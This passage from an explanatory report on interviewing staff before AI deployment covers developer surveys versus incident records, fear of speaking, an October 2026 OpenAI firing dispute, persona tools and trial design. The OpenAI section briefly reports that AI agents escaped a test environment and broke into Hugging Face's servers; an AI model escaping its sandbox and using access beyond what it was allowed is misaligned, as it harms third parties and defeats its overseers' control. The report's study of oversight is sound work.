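Gao and colleagues also compared what developers say with a record of real failures. They analysed 16 interviews of about an hour each, surveyed 86 other practitioners, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems. The table lists concerns in order of the importance survey respondents gave them. The last column totals more than 100% because one incident can involve several kinds of failure.

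| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Faults in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe storage or handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
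| Unreliable results | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The survey ranked the problems in nearly the opposite order to the incident record. Respondents gave the lowest score to unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on the output, yet it was a factor in nearly a third of the incidents. In one case, an automated system dismissed employees without human oversight. The interviews matched the record more closely, since the concern that most interviewees raised was the second most common kind of incident.

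The survey question may partly explain the difference. Respondents rated how important each concern was, and nearly all of them rated nearly every concern as important. Even for unintended use, 81% chose "very" or "extremely". The highest and lowest average ratings are only 0.35 points apart. An interviewer who asks a manager to score ten risks out of five will probably also get mostly fours and fives. Asking which risk took up the most working time last month would be more informative.

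The incident record is incomplete too. The database relies on public submissions and news coverage, so it contains mostly what users can see. A customer notices when a chatbot gives a harmful answer but can't tell that the training data was faulty. Dangers that developers take seriously and prevent don't appear in the database either. The developers in the study hadn't necessarily built any of the systems in the database. Safety-critical systems were involved in 20% of the incidents but made up only about 10% of the systems the developers described.

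The researchers sorted the incidents into categories taken from the interviews. The comparison can therefore show that developers give too little weight to a problem they mentioned, but it is poorly suited to finding one that none of them mentioned. To look for such problems, someone would have to sort the incidents before reading the interviews.

The gap over unintended use is still plausible, because developers often have no way of learning about such use. Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. One interviewee said he ended up dealing with "basically the problems that I see". Interviewers should ask developers about training data, but ask users how people misuse the system.

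Fourteen of the 16 developers said they tested their models for failures, but for some this meant trying a few randomly chosen questions and reading the answers, while others combined automatic measures with human review. Gao and colleagues didn't watch anyone at work, so these accounts are self-reported. The interviewer can ask to see the last test and its results.

### Fear of speaking

People who know about a problem may keep quiet because they expect to be blamed. A nurse in the infusion-pump study wondered who would be held responsible if a patient died, and some Duke physicians feared being sued for malpractice.

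Fear makes a nurse's silence less reassuring, but her warning is still useful evidence. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody watches the alert screen at night. A nurse who feels safe will report this nine times out of ten if it is true, and one time in twenty if it is false. If she mentions no problem, the chance falls to about 4%. If fear means that nurses report the problem only three times in ten when it is real, and false reports stay as rare, the same silence lowers the chance only to 24%. A report from a frightened nurse raises it to 72%.

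These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fear mostly makes reassuring answers less reliable. Interviewing more people doesn't help much, because nurses on the same ward are likely to be afraid of the same manager. A hospital that hears no complaints from a ward where people are frightened has learned very little, and should check the log or watch a shift instead.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

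A dispute in October 2026 shows why evaluators can't assume that staff will be candid with them, even when the company has invited the evaluation. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The company asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

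OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The company did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

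The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been discussing with people outside the company how to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

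The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes internal policies for the investigation as "being developed in real time". An employee deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator's question now has to guess which description is accurate, after three colleagues have lost their jobs. The letter also says that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak". That is the view of three people with a grievance rather than a survey of those who remain, but the fear would be understandable under either account.

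Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An evaluator can likewise ask a company, before the first interview, to state in writing which subjects staff may discuss, which documents they may share, and whom to ask when unsure. The interviewer then shows this statement to each person at the start. It protects confidential information as well as the employee, so a company worried about leaks has reason to agree to it.

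### Who asks the questions, and who sees the notes

An interviewer from outside the organisation has less reason to want a particular answer. Kim and colleagues designed their method for use by third parties, to reduce conflicts of interest, but they acknowledge that outsiders may not get access to critical information. Outsiders also miss things that an insider would recognise, such as a polite phrase that everyone on a hospital ward knows to mean "no". The interviewer's independence also doesn't protect interviewees from losing their jobs over what they say.

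Independence is a matter of degree. In the study of software agents described earlier, Microsoft researchers mostly interviewed Microsoft developers. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the centre that funded Kim and colleagues, and large accounting firms could sell the kind of assurance their paper recommends. Neither fact shows that anyone altered a finding. For the invented hospital, a sensible choice of interviewer would be a safety officer from another hospital who understands wards but has no authority over the nurses and no stake in the launch.

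Keeping interviewees anonymous is harder than it sounds. Kim and colleagues told people that taking part was voluntary and that they could decline any question. They identified speakers by codes instead of names, removed the codes from sensitive quotations, and limited what they revealed about each organisation. These measures would not be enough on a ward with two nurses at night, because a manager who read "a night nurse said on Tuesday" could check the rota and narrow the speaker down to two people.

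The hospital can avoid the problem by reporting the results of a check instead of the remark that prompted it. After a nurse says that nobody looks at the screen before four, the interviewer asks for the alarm logs from every ward, including those where nobody complained. The committee can then see that staff take several hours to open most night alarms, without needing to know who suggested looking.

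Managers should see only the claims and the evidence for them. The interviewer keeps the raw notes, and perhaps one other person reads them to check the interpretation. Nobody else can then tell whether the interviewer understood the nurse correctly. Gao and colleagues had the same problem because their ethics rules prevented them from sharing transcripts, so they published their questions and analysis instead. Before starting, the interviewer should also explain that protecting a patient in immediate danger comes before confidentiality, and that investigators may be entitled to ask for the notes after a death.

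### Would a checklist or a simulated nurse do as well?

Interviews take staff away from patients, so a hospital should ask whether a method that takes less staff time would find the same problems. People who commented on the method by Kim and colleagues suggested replacing some interviews with emails. That would work for a question like "Which version of the model is running?" It would work less well for a question about last night's alarms, because an email leaves a permanent record and gives the nurse time to describe the procedure instead of what happened.

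The most relevant experiment is in *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a web tool of the same name for finding harmful design choices before anyone builds the system. A developer lays out the plan as blocks, one for each stage, such as collecting data or testing. Colleagues without a technical background then go through the blocks with a short checklist. They can also describe invented people whom the system might affect, called *personas*, and a language model (GPT-4) plays these people and reacts to the plan.

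Eighteen practitioners took part, in six teams of one developer, one product manager and one designer. The developers wrote the plans, and the other 12 people looked for harms using three tools in turn, for about 15 minutes each: the full version, a version without personas, and a Google Docs worksheet based on an existing framework for spotting harms. They found an average of 5.6 harms with the full version and 1.9 with the worksheet.

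Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool had produced which harm, also rated the harms found with the full version as 15% more likely to occur. The ratings showed no significant difference in severity. But the two raters' first judgments agreed only modestly, at 0.53 for likelihood and 0.30 for severity on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the differences by discussion.

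Tripling the number of harms identified in 15 minutes is impressive. Most of the 12 reviewers mainly credited the personas, which they found especially useful for unfamiliar subjects or when working alone. But the full tool also had the checklist and a clearer layout, so the personas can't explain the whole difference between its results and the worksheet's.

Wu and colleagues adapted the scenarios in their experiment from real cases in the AI Incident Database, so they knew what harm had followed. They counted and rated the harms that people imagined, but did not report how often anyone predicted the harm that occurred. That comparison would have been especially useful, because a long list of plausible harms helps less if it omits the real one.

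The paper did not compare personas with interviews, and it describes the personas as a starting point, not a substitute for talking to real stakeholders. A simulated night nurse would probably complain about too many alarms, because that is a common complaint among nurses, but would not reveal that the healthcare assistant on a particular ward has no login. Personas and checklists help interviewers prepare questions, but the answers have to come from people on the ward.

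The best evidence that interviews find something extra is the prescribing study by Savage and colleagues, but it compared interviews with a review of records, not with a checklist. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write a deployment plan for a simulated ward, plant ten false assumptions in it, and brief actors or nurses on how the ward works. Some teams would interview the staff, some would use a checklist, and others would use personas. The researchers would then count the planted assumptions each team found, the false alarms it raised, and the hours it took.

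### Does interviewing reduce harm?

Finding more false beliefs is useful only if somebody then fixes the problems and fewer people come to harm. Research on tools for responsible AI seldom checks whether this happens. De Miguel Velazquez cites a systematic review which found that researchers often test whether such tools are easy to use, not whether they achieve their purpose. Kim and colleagues cite another review, which found that about two-thirds of the tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. The premortem experiments mostly measured how confident people were and what reasons they listed.

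Kim and colleagues say a true test would be a randomised study over several years. Assessors would diagnose a system's problems, help the organisation fix them, and later check whether the system had improved more than it would have under another approach or the organisation's usual practice. They considered this study outside the scope of their paper and did not run it. No such trial seems to exist for interviews before deployment.

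Researchers could recruit hospitals that are about to switch on the same deterioration alerts and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would follow its normal safety process. The second would add interviews with people in every role, including night staff, and get time to act on the findings. The third would spend the same number of staff hours on a checklist, because extra attention of any kind might help.

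The main outcome would be the share of deteriorating patients whom a clinician examines within 30 minutes of an alert. Reviewers who don't know which group a hospital belongs to would judge this from the records. The trial would also count deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care. These are better measures than the number of false beliefs found, since hospitals that look for them will find more, or the number of incident reports, since interviews may encourage staff to report things they used to ignore. Three months would be enough for the interviews and repairs. Measurement would then continue for at least a year, so that the results cover new staff and one or two software updates.

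Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose interviews raise the share of patients examined in time from 60% to 70%. If the researchers could assign patients individually, about 350 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But patients in the same hospital tend to have similar experiences, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients studied per hospital and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between hospitals. With 200 patients per hospital and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is about 11, so each group needs about 20 hospitals.

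Detecting a reduction in harm would take many more hospitals. If serious harm fell from 2% of patients to 1.5%, each group would need about 65 hospitals, assuming 1,000 patients per hospital and a *ρ* of 0.005. Studying more patients at each hospital would help only a little. This is a good reason to measure the speed of response first, although a faster response doesn't guarantee that patients do better, as the English X-ray trial showed with its faster reports.

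The trial could also miss a benefit. If interviews at one hospital exposed a fault in the software itself, the researchers would have to tell the vendor, who would presumably fix it for every customer. Patients in the comparison group would then be safer too, which would shrink the difference between the groups.
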